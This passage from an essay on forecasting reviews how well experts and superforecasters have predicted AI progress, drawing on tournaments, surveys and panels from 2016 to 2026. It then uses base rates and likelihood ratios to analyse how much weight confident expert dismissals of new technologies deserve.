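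Some experts did much better than others, and their style of thinking predicted this better than their politics or qualifications did. Tetlock called the two styles "hedgehog" and "fox", labels he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs explained events with one big theory and applied it confidently to new cases. Foxes drew on several theories, looked for reasons they might be wrong, and avoided probabilities of 0% and 100%. Foxes were better calibrated and better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range forecasts in their own specialities, apparently because their extra knowledge gave them more ways to defend their theory.

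One defence of the hedgehogs is that a bold thinker who is usually wrong may still foresee a great change that cautious people miss, and that a false alarm may do less harm than a surprise. Tetlock adjusted the scores in several ways to allow for such arguments, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

Tetlock asked his experts about elections, wars and economic growth, not about whether an invention would work. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues thought AI might look even harder to predict because it depends on scientific breakthroughs, but they pointed out that long-run progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been remarkably regular. Overconfidence comes more from the forecaster than from the subject, so it probably carries over to technology. There is no similar reason to expect the 15% figure to carry over, because it depends on how often the events in Tetlock's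 questions happened.

In 2023, Tetlock returned to the oldest forecasts with Christopher Karvetski, Ville Satopää and Kevin Chen. He had asked experts in 1988 and 1997 for the probability that particular countries would acquire nuclear weapons, or that their borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The researchers chose these subjects because both change slowly, which gave the forecasters a reasonable chance of success. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, where accuracy also declined faster. So expertise can help even with long-range forecasts, but it helped on only one of two subjects that had seemed equally promising.

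### The 2022 tournament

Forecasters cannot improve without learning how their predictions turned out, which may take a century for the largest risks. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) gave this slow feedback as one reason ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to questions about these risks. From June to October of that year, the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran a tournament designed for such questions. Of the 169 participants, some were experts on AI, climate, nuclear war or pandemics, and others were superforecasters. Tetlock and his collaborators had first used that name for the most accurate 2% of forecasters in an earlier tournament on world politics, run for the American intelligence agencies.

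Participants in an existential risk forecasting tournament answered 172 questions and tried to change one another's minds. The organisers wanted to know whether people who forecast the next few years well also held distinctive views about the distant future. By mid-2025, the organisers could settle 38 of the questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* describes the results.

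The largest surprises were about AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome. MATH is a set of competition math problems, MMLU is a set of exam questions from many subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
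| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the Brier scores are

(0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95 for the superforecasters

(0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84 for the domain experts

Both scores are very poor, and they understate the gap between the groups, since the experts thought the event nearly four times as likely as the superforecasters did. The log score shows the gap more clearly, with a penalty of about 3.8 for the superforecasters and 2.5 for the experts. If all four outcomes are treated as yes-or-no questions, the average Brier score is 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts, while someone who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

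These results are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones, because all four outcomes depended on how fast language models improved. If the outcomes had been unrelated, the superforecasters' figures would imply odds of about one in 32,000 against all of them happening, and the experts' about one in 500. The timing was also unlucky, since the tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, after which money and talent poured into the field.

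Domain experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did on both AI and climate technology. This made them more accurate on AI, where progress was fast, and less accurate on the climate questions, where it was slow. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million tonnes and the experts 0.60 million, which were 32 and 60 times too high. The experts may therefore have done better on AI because they were more hopeful about technology in general, rather than because they knew the subject.

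The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked around the third percentile among the participants.

Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, though. One rule assumed no change, and the other extended the current trend. Both had an advantage, because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to slightly beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. This suggests that a reader who extends the trend in past AI scores can forecast about as well as individual specialists, at least over two or three years.

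Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Participants who thought AI very dangerous were about as accurate at short-range forecasting as those who thought it safe. This is weak evidence either way, because few of the questions were about AI, and skill at predicting next year's hydrogen price may have little to do with skill at predicting the fate of humanity. But it means nobody can yet cite a good record in this tournament as a reason to trust their long-run forecasts.

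The next questions resolve in 2030. For one of them, participants estimated the chance that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put it at 1% and domain experts at 9%, almost the same as their estimates for the Olympiad.

### One year ahead

A shorter horizon removes much of the uncertainty. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, invited anyone to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Dean and Lifland (2025) count 421 respondents in *AI 2025 Forecasts* after removing unusable entries. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, compared the forecasts with the results.

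| Question | At the time | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench, tasks from hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, simple jobs on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
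| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% | 73% |

The FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right because two errors cancelled out. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was around 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and around 10% above it afterwards. In May 2025, Epoch AI's own analyst expected the score to clearly exceed 50%, and later blamed the error partly on reading too much into o3.

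On Cybench, respondents' forecasts were 20 points too low. Some ignored the existing trend and reasoned from how hard the tasks looked. Others thought AI companies would hesitate to publish high scores on a hacking test for fear of scrutiny. On SWE-bench, the forecasts were 7 points too high. Respondents reasoned that companies were training hard for that benchmark and that scores often rise quickly until they approach the maximum. Epoch AI still considers this reasoning sound, and the miss may just have been bad luck.

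The error about revenue was the largest in dollars, and a stale figure caused part of it. The survey's starting point of $4.7 billion included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year the true total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecaster expected revenue to multiply by 16/4.7, or about 3.4, and the same growth from the correct starting point would have given

6.4 × 3.4 ≈ $21.8 billion

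The old number therefore accounts for nearly half of the error, measured in ratios. The rest comes from revenue growing by a factor of about 4.8 instead of 3.4. These forecasters were more excited about AI than almost anyone, so excessive caution about AI in general can't explain the error.

The respondents had volunteered after seeing the survey on social media or in a newsletter. Nearly three-quarters claimed professional or academic experience in AI, mostly of five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would turn out extremely badly. This sample cannot represent AI experts as a whole. But enthusiasts would probably aim too high, so their underestimates of revenue and hacking are more informative than their overestimate of how much the public would worry about AI.

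Respondents could also add an 80% range to each forecast, and a little over a third did. About 77% of the 906 ranges contained the result, very close to the 80% expected of a well-calibrated group. Tetlock's experts were much less well calibrated. Respondents were badly overconfident only on the revenue question, where 58% of ranges contained the result. But the ranges cover only seven events, and people who choose to state a range may be more careful than the rest.

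Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official rating of the danger from its models in each of four categories. They gave 60% for cybersecurity and 65% for the ability to act independently, and both ratings rose. They gave only 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that rating rose too. Many had argued that a model was unlikely to invent a new kind of threat, which Epoch AI thinks was right. But a model could also meet the definition by giving a beginner meaningful help in producing a threat, and they wrongly expected models to fall short of that too. The three forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% to every question. OpenAI deleted the fourth category, persuasion, from its framework in April 2025, so nobody could settle that question.

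Forecasting benchmarks accurately doesn't show that someone is right about when machines will overtake people. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* takes the respondents' good benchmark forecasts as support for their belief that this would happen by 2030, while calling the inference naive. But respondents who expected it after 2030 forecast the benchmarks equally well, or very slightly better. Two people can agree about next year's score on a set of software repairs and still disagree by decades about when a machine could run a company, because they disagree about what the score means.

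The AI Futures Project's staff, who helped design the survey and are known for expecting very rapid progress, mostly did well. Three of them came 10th, 16th and 41st among 413 ranked entrants. They beat the crowd on hacking and public opinion, and each did worst on a benchmark where they had overestimated the score. A 2026 edition closed on 25 January. Its questions about benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up research cover the whole of 2026, so there are no final results yet.

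### What AI researchers expected in 2016 and 2023

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed a broader and less self-selected group. In the spring of 2016 they wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the previous year, and 352 people (21%) replied. Each gave dates or probabilities for some of 32 milestones, such as folding laundry as quickly as a shop assistant. They also estimated when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance of this within 45 years.

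Levermore (2023), a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, judged that ten of the 32 milestones had happened by February 2023, and that the researchers had expected about nine. Their score got worse when he lengthened or shortened all their expected times by a factor of 1.5, so as a group they had the general pace about right.

Their Brier score was 0.21, which Levermore considered fairly good. It is less impressive against the lazy forecaster from the first section. With ten of 32 milestones met, someone who said 31% for every one of them would also have scored

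0.31 × 0.69 ≈ 0.21

This comparison is a little unfair to the researchers. The lazy forecaster needs to know the overall success rate in advance, and Levermore rounded the researchers' probabilities down, which made them somewhat less accurate. The researchers also had some idea of which milestones would come first, since their score worsened to 0.31 when Levermore randomly shuffled their forecasts among the milestones. But their knowledge of individual tasks seems to have made their forecasts little better than a good guess at the overall success rate.

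Metaculus found a similar Brier score, 0.207, for its own yes-or-no questions on AI. A critic called this near chance, but Metaculus disagreed because answering 50% every time would give a worse score of 0.25. As with the researchers, we can't tell how much skill the score reflects without knowing what share of the events happened.

Text and software milestones came sooner than the researchers expected, while those in games and robotics came later. The table uses the median waits from the surveys and, for the first five rows, Levermore's verdicts after six and a half years. He could not have included the two mathematical results, which came after his verdicts.

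| Milestone | Survey | Median wait | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at new levels of the game Angry Birds | 2016 | 3 years | Not met after 6.5 years |
| Fold laundry like a shop assistant | 2016 | 5.6 years | Not met after 6.5 years |
| Beat the best players of StarCraft II from video alone | 2016 | 6 years | Not met after 6.5 years |
| Write simple, readable Python programs | 2016 | 8.2 years | Met within 6.5 years |
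| Turn a short video of a scene into one from a new angle | 2016 | 11.6 years | Met within 6.5 years |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2016 | 33.8 years | Met after about 9.5 years |
| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | 2023 | 27 years | Met, or nearly, after 3 years |

The Putnam is a math contest for North American undergraduates, so hard that many entrants score zero. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the top human score was 90. The researchers had predicted this would happen around 2050.

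Some of the verdicts are debatable. Levermore counted the milestone of beating professionals at all Atari games as unmet in 2023, while *Atari early*, a blog post on the same survey, treated it as met ahead of schedule. He also judged that no AI could yet write a high-school history essay that would earn a high grade, which many history teachers in early 2023 would have disputed. Part of the difficulty is that the survey defined "feasible" as something one of the best-funded laboratories could do within a year if it chose to, and outsiders can only see what laboratories have done. Levermore thought the true number of milestones met could be anywhere from 7 to 15.

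The researchers repeated the survey in 2022 and again in autumn 2023, when they surveyed 2,778 people (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The date by which machines were forecast to have an even chance of outperforming people at every task barely moved between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, but fell to 2047 in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT was released between the last two surveys. Forecasts for individual tasks changed much less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, the forecasts for 21 moved earlier and those for 11 moved later, and the average shift was one year.

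These long-range dates varied with the wording of the question and with who answered it. Half of the respondents named the year by which something would have a 50% chance of happening, and the other half gave the chance that it would happen by certain years. The two questions are logically equivalent, but in 2023 answers to the first put machines that outperform people at every task 17 years away, and answers to the second put them 34 years away. Changing "every task" to "every occupation" moved the date from 2047 to 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so most of that 69-year gap presumably comes from the wording. In 2016, researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected machines to outperform people at every task in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. By 2023 the gap between Asia and everywhere else was only 11 years.

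A reader should therefore hesitate before quoting 2047 as what experts believe. Rephrasing the question doubles how far away the date is, so the date reflects a vague impression, however many people answered.

The forecasts about mathematics were too far off for any of these problems to explain. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave an even chance that by 2050, 27 years away, an AI could take a list of long-unsolved problems, such as the Millennium problems, and solve one without further human help. Tao later suggested the same year for the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem three years after the survey. Its agents may have had more guidance than the question allows, but even if AI needs another two years to work without that help, the estimate will have been five times too long. Researchers also expected it to take 22 years for AI to routinely produce theorems fit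 for the top mathematics journals. By the end of 2026 AI had proved several results well above that standard, though people had usually chosen what to prove.

One possible reason is that few AI researchers are mathematicians, and they may have seen these tasks as the most advanced human thinking. Another is that the respondents saw less of the newest work than one might assume. In 2023, industry researchers were only 61% as likely to respond as the average researcher, and by then companies were building most of the strongest models.

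### A panel that answers every month

Surveys several years apart cannot show when people change their minds, so the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. The panel includes more than 330 computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people from AI companies, along with 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public. Participants take the task seriously, spending a median of 44 minutes on each survey and writing more than 460,000 words of reasons in the first three rounds, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

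One of the forecasts proved too conservative within weeks. In late 2025 the panel predicted the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% shortly after the survey closed, four or five years earlier than the median expert expected.

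A reader pointed out that the section had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and between them they had solved three different problems. Luck could explain some of the jump but probably not all of it, because a model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more of 15 problems only about 5% of the time.

Something similar happened with a measurement by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do unaided. METR times human experts on software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. On 20 April 2026 the record was 1.5 hours. The panel expected it to reach between 3 and 3.5 hours by the end of the year, with experts at 3.4 and superforecasters at 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's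 Mythos model.

The experts had expected about 1.18 doublings by the end of December, and 1.05 appeared in 18 days. This makes progress look faster than it was, because Anthropic had built the model before the survey began and METR published its measurement during the survey. Still, more than seven months of the year remained. By December the best public models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. That isn't the same as METR's 80% success rate, but it suggests that the panel's forecast was much too low. The same experts gave even odds of reaching eight hours by 2030, and the superforecasters by 2028.

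In mid-2025, and again in April and May 2026, panel members rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale where electricity counts as 8 and agriculture as 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters, who had more to correct after the 2022 tournament, raised their average about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the gap between the two groups by about half. Among all participants, 15% raised their rating by more than a point, but 11% lowered it by more than a point.

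Members also gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. To qualify, a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost, a definition close to Altman's idea of superhuman machine intelligence. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050. That implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050, half of the 80%, and the same method gives about 20% by 2039. The AI Digest's volunteers had expected machines to pass a stricter test, which apparently included physical work, by 2030. Both groups contain well-informed people, and the 20-year difference shows how much a forecast depends on whom a researcher invites.

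### When the rules decide the score

LEAP's members also estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem. For 2030, both experts and superforecasters gave a median of about 20%. Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who also works on the panel, said 40% and explains his estimate in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

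Mayland started with the rules of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes. It accepts a solution only after a suitable journal or similar outlet has published it, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians generally agree that it is right. To count for 2027, a solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025, so he put 2027 at 2%. He will almost certainly get an excellent Brier score of 0.0004 for this, even though AI solved one of the problems in 2026. That score would reflect the prize rules, so it wouldn't show that he was right to doubt AI.

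For his 2030 forecast, Mayland considered how long the problems had gone unsolved, the pace of progress on mathematical benchmarks, and above all a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In early 2025 Hassabis had said that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem, and later press reports suggested that it was Navier–Stokes. Mayland had to decide whether this was a serious estimate or sales talk, since Hassabis had strong reason to exaggerate but also had information that outsiders could not check. He gave the remark more weight than other members of the panel did, but still settled on only 40%. Hassabis was a few months too early about the date and wrong about the company, since OpenAI solved a Millennium problem first.

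Another of the panel's questions was when an AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test that compares their forecasts. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the public by 2033. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (Good Judgment, 2026) objects that many of those who gave an early date also thought such a win would mean little. Many of the test's questions concern weather, sport and financial data, where a machine has an advantage in gathering information, and organisers test so many systems that one might win by chance.

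In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported roughly equal performance, about two years before superforecasters had expected AI to win outright. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied that the human scores all came from 2024, so the AI models were being compared with old human forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, which gives it a reason to object, but a live contest also failed to settle the question. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 a year earlier. The 2026 margin was far too small to be statistically significant.

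### Which forecasts erred, and by how much

The biggest errors were underestimates of progress in mathematics. Researchers expected AI to take about 3.6 times as long as it did to earn top marks in the Putnam, and up to nine times as long to solve a famous open problem. Superforecasters gave AI a 1 in 43 chance of winning an Olympiad gold medal. Forecasts for programming and hacking also tended to be too low, except on SWE-bench, but forecasts made only a year ahead were rarely off by more than 20 percentage points. In robotics and some games, researchers expected progress sooner than it came. Forecasts about AI outside the laboratory showed no consistent pattern. The AI Digest's respondents expected about half the revenue that AI companies earned and three times the public concern that pollsters found.

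The errors known so far make forecasters look more cautious than they were. A milestone predicted to take 27 years can be settled after three only if it comes early, and nobody will find out whether the prediction was too optimistic until after 2050. The fairest evidence therefore comes from questions with a fixed date, which an organiser can settle whatever the outcome. On the tournament's four AI questions, both groups expected too little progress. On the AI Digest's five benchmarks, the median forecast was clearly too low twice, too high once and about right twice. For the 32 milestones from 2016, researchers had expected a total of nine to be reached within six and a half years, and ten were.

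## How much weight a confident dismissal deserves

Altman's list includes flight, nuclear power and space travel, all of which experts confidently and wrongly dismissed. These cases show that experts can be wrong when they call something impossible, but not how often such dismissals fail. We therefore can't conclude from the list that an expert who dismisses something today is probably wrong.

### A thousand proposals

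Suppose, for illustration, that inventors propose 1,000 technologies and 50 eventually succeed. Experts confidently dismiss 60% of the eventual successes and 95% of the eventual failures.

| | Will succeed | Will fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissed | 30 | 902 | 932 |
| Not dismissed | 20 | 48 | 68 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 30 of the 932 dismissed technologies succeed, or about 3.2%, compared with 5% of all the proposals. Somebody who searches the archives will therefore find 30 genuine, embarrassing quotations, nearly three times as many as Altman printed. These quotations are misleading because of a selection effect, in which people collect the 30 dismissals that proved wrong and forget the 902 that held up.

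A reader also can't judge the experts by the length of the list. Suppose inventors make 6,000 proposals, of which 300 succeed, and much better experts dismiss only 10% of those successes. A compiler again finds 30 quotations, but a dismissed technology now succeeds only about 0.55% of the time.

To see how far a dismissal should change a reader's mind, let b be the base rate, meaning the share of all proposals that succeed. Let s be the share of successes that experts dismiss and f the share of failures that they dismiss. Out of N proposals, the experts dismiss Nbs successes and N(1 − b)f failures. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that a dismissed technology will succeed:

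b/(1 − b) × s/f

The first fraction is the odds of success before anyone heard from the experts. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a dismissal if the technology will succeed divided by the probability of a dismissal if it will fail. In the example it is 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63. The odds of success therefore fall from 1:19 to about 1:30, which is the same 3.2% probability.

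| Base rate | Successes dismissed | Failures dismissed | Likelihood ratio | Chance of success after a dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 95% | 0.63 | 3.2% |
| 5% | 10% | 95% | 0.11 | 0.55% |
| 5% | 95% | 95% | 1 | 5% |
| 30% | 60% | 95% | 0.63 | 21% |
| 80% | 60% | 95% | 0.63 | 72% |

If experts dismiss 95% of everything, good or bad, their dismissals are right 95% of the time, but listeners learn nothing from them. The 80% in the last row is roughly the share of Kahn and Wiener's computing and communication forecasts that came true. In a field like that, a technology is still more likely than not to arrive even after an informative dismissal.

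The experts in the first row provide much more information when they decline to dismiss a technology than when they dismiss one. They decline to dismiss 40% of the technologies that succeed and 5% of those that fail, so the likelihood ratio is 0.40/0.05, or 8. About 30% of the technologies they don't dismiss succeed.

Nobody knows the real values of s and f, because the scored collections of forecasts contain so few dismissals. The base rate depends on what counts as a proposal, and including every perpetual motion machine would push it close to zero. This choice matters a great deal for the largest claims about AI. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky says a common reaction to the idea that AI will transform the world this century is that such a wild claim needs very strong arguments. He reacted that way himself at first and still thinks it reasonable, but he came to disagree because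 he sees reasons to think such a change somewhat likely even before looking at the details of AI research. In terms of the example, he thinks 5% is the wrong starting probability.

### Usually right and still overconfident

Suppose an expert dismisses 932 technologies, and 902 of them fail. That is an excellent record, but the other 30, or 3.2%, succeed. "It will never work" suggests a probability of success far below that. If the expert means 0.1%, only about one of the 932 should succeed.

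As with Tetlock's experts, the Brier score barely penalizes this mistake. Someone who says 0.1% every time averages 0.0321, and someone who says 3.2% averages 0.0311. The log score separates them more clearly, with average penalties of 0.22 and 0.14.

The difference matters most to people who have to decide whether to prepare. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L if the technology arrives, it is worth buying when the probability of arrival is greater than C/L. If the precaution costs $1 million and the loss would be $100 million, that threshold is 1%. A reader who believes the expert's 0.1% will therefore do nothing, but one who knows the true rate of 3.2% will buy the precaution. Preparing for all 932 dismissed technologies would cost $932 million and avoid $3 billion in losses, even though 902 of the precautions would turn out to be unnecessary. If each precaution cost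 $5 million, however, it would be better to do nothing.

### Clarke's law and Asimov's exception

In *Hazards of Prophecy*, Clarke (1962) sorts the famous failed predictions into two kinds. One is a failure of nerve, in which the critic has all the necessary facts but cannot accept where they lead. In 1941, for example, the Canadian astronomer J. W. Campbell calculated that a rocket would have to weigh a million tons at take-off to carry one pound to the Moon and back. Clarke put the correct figure at about one ton. He found nothing wrong with Campbell's mathematics, but Campbell had assumed a wasteful route and such weak acceleration that the rocket would burn most of its fuel working against gravity.

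In a failure of imagination, the critic handles the known facts correctly but doesn't allow for undiscovered ones. Clarke's main example is the French philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that people could never learn the chemical composition of the stars. Within three decades, scientists were doing so by analysing starlight. A reader in 1941 could have caught Campbell's mistake because better calculations were already in print, but nothing a reader could look up in 1835 would have corrected Comte's. The only defence against a mistake like Comte's is to leave some probability for discoveries that nobody can describe yet.

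Clarke's first law is that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something possible is almost certainly right, and one who calls something impossible is "very probably wrong". He joked that in physics "elderly" means over thirty. Taken seriously, the second half of the law requires

b/(1 − b) × s/f > 1

With the likelihood ratio of 0.63 from the example, Clarke's claim that a dismissal is probably wrong holds only if more than 61% of all proposals succeed. With a base rate of 5%, experts would have to be 19 times as likely to dismiss a proposal that succeeds as one that fails, and betting against them would be very profitable. Clarke's evidence was a collection of failed predictions, which cannot establish either condition.

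Clarke also claimed that people will achieve anything theoretically possible "if it is desired greatly enough". No failure could refute this, since a believer can always reply that people did not want the thing enough. Clarke's own chapter includes a case that is awkward for the claim. Charles Babbage spent £17,000 of public money and much of his own fortune on a mechanical computer, but could not finish it because nobody could yet make parts precise enough.

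Isaac Asimov accepted Clarke's law but added an exception, which The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Clarke's Laws* dates to February 1977. He wrote that when the lay public rallies with great fervour around an idea that distinguished scientists denounce, the scientists are probably right. *Asimov’s Corollary* (2025), a blog post by a physics textbook author, quotes him as reasoning that people believe what comforts them. This amounts to a claim about base rates, that a smaller share of comforting ideas will be true because they can stay popular without evidence.

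The corollary gives no clear answer about superhuman machine intelligence, because eminent researchers disagree about it, and some people find the prospect comforting while others take comfort in thinking it will never happen.

### Yudkowsky's missing fire alarm

In *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), an American writer who has warned about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, explains why "decades away" sounds the same whether it is true or not. He argues that an expert who says "fifty years" usually means "I don't see how to do it", which can be equally true 50 years and two years before the invention. He cites Wilbur Wright and Fermi, who each doubted an invention two or three years before building it himself. He doesn't conclude from these cases that an invention forecast to take fifty years will really take two.

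Suppose 99% of experts would say "decades away" when a technology is decades away, and 95% would say it when the technology is two years away. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, so hearing the forecast should barely change anyone's mind.

Yudkowsky gives two reasons why experts can't see an invention coming. First, progress depends on the people who know the most, and an average expert doesn't know what the leading group has already worked out. Second, experts judge difficulty by today's tools, which keep improving. When he asked on Twitter how old a machine-learning result has to be before one graduate student can reproduce it in a week, the most common answer was five years. Researchers at the frontier always find their work hard because they move on to harder problems as soon as the tools improve.

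Most members of a panel of famous AI researchers had just agreed at a conference that human-level AI was very far off. The panellists were then asked to name the least impressive thing they were very confident could not be done within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. One said a robot that puts away clean dishes without breaking any. The other said a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, short puzzles that require a program to work out what a pronoun refers to. Scores at the time were between 50% and 60%, and a new method reached about 70% within months. Language models passed 80% in 2019, apparently just after the two years were up. The second panellist was therefore probably right, but only narrowly, even though the task was chosen as a safe bet.

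The essay's title comes from a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it reported it only 10% of the time. A fire alarm makes it socially safe to leave. Yudkowsky expected that no AI achievement would have this effect, since people could always argue that the task was easier than it had looked. When the Riemann hypothesis was proved, Musk announced superintelligence and LeCun made fun of him, which suggests that Yudkowsky was right.

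One reader replied with an example about a 20-sided die. A person who rolls it until a 1 comes up should always expect to need 20 more rolls, even just before the 1 appears. This is correct reasoning, and the same person gives the next two rolls a chance of

1 − (19/20)² ≈ 10%

So Wright could sensibly have expected to wait decades on average, as long as he gave about a 10% chance to the wait ending within two years. The examples are evidence against treating a long expected wait as a guarantee, but they don't show that the expected wait was too long.

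Yudkowsky also points to a 77-year gap in the 2016 survey between the dates AI researchers gave for automating every task and for automating every occupation. He takes it as a sign that they had no real model of progress. Another reader pointed out that the researchers asked about occupations had first given dates for several individual occupations, including one they thought would take especially long, and may have pushed back the date for all occupations to stay consistent. That probably explains part of the gap, but people with a firm view of the future would not have moved the date so far.

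Yudkowsky's argument also counts against confident predictions of early arrival. He thought people could rarely time such developments more than a year or two ahead. This roughly fits the AI Digest survey, where forecasts of benchmark scores one year ahead were fairly good.

### Experts and rocks

"Heuristics That Almost Always Work", an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, argues that a sceptic with an excellent record may be no use to anyone. His first example is a security guard at a shop that almost never gets robbed. The guard comes to assume that every noise is the wind and stops checking. He is right 99.9% of the time, but a rock with "there are no robbers" written on it would do the job as well. Because he gives the same answer whether or not there is a robber, his answer has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. Alexander thinks that a futurist who denies every predicted upheaval is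 just as useless, even if nobody has a better record.

Alexander also worries about what happens when many experts use the same rock. Suppose ten experts from the first example all dismiss a technology. If they judged it independently, the likelihood ratio is

0.63¹⁰ ≈ 0.01

and the chance of success falls from 5% to about 0.05%. If they all relied on one rule of thumb, the ten dismissals are worth no more than one, and the chance is still 3.2%. A reader who mistakes the second case for the first will underestimate the chance by a factor of about 60.

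Zvi Mowshowitz's reply, *Rock is Strong*, begins by partly defending the rock. In some situations, people who only want an answer that is almost always right can rely on the rock. That may be enough for somebody deciding whether to believe a press release, but not for a government deciding whether to prepare for a rare disaster.

To distinguish an expert from someone who always says no, we can look for cases where the expert said yes. Brooks meets this test because he expected some things, such as weekly tourist flights to the edge of space, that still haven't happened.

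### Ten steps to 0.4%

A forecaster can know this history and still be very doubtful. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) discuss Clarke and the famous failed dismissals in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, and then put the probability at 0.4%. They wrote the paper for an Open Philanthropy contest that defined transformative AGI, roughly, as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They list ten things that must happen by 2043 and estimate the probability of each, assuming the previous ones have happened.

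| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI learns faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not delay it past 2043 | 70% | 0.74% |
| Caution or accidents with AI do not delay it | 90% | 0.67% |
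| War does not delay it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not delay it | 90% | 0.42% |
| Economic depression does not delay it | 95% | 0.40% |

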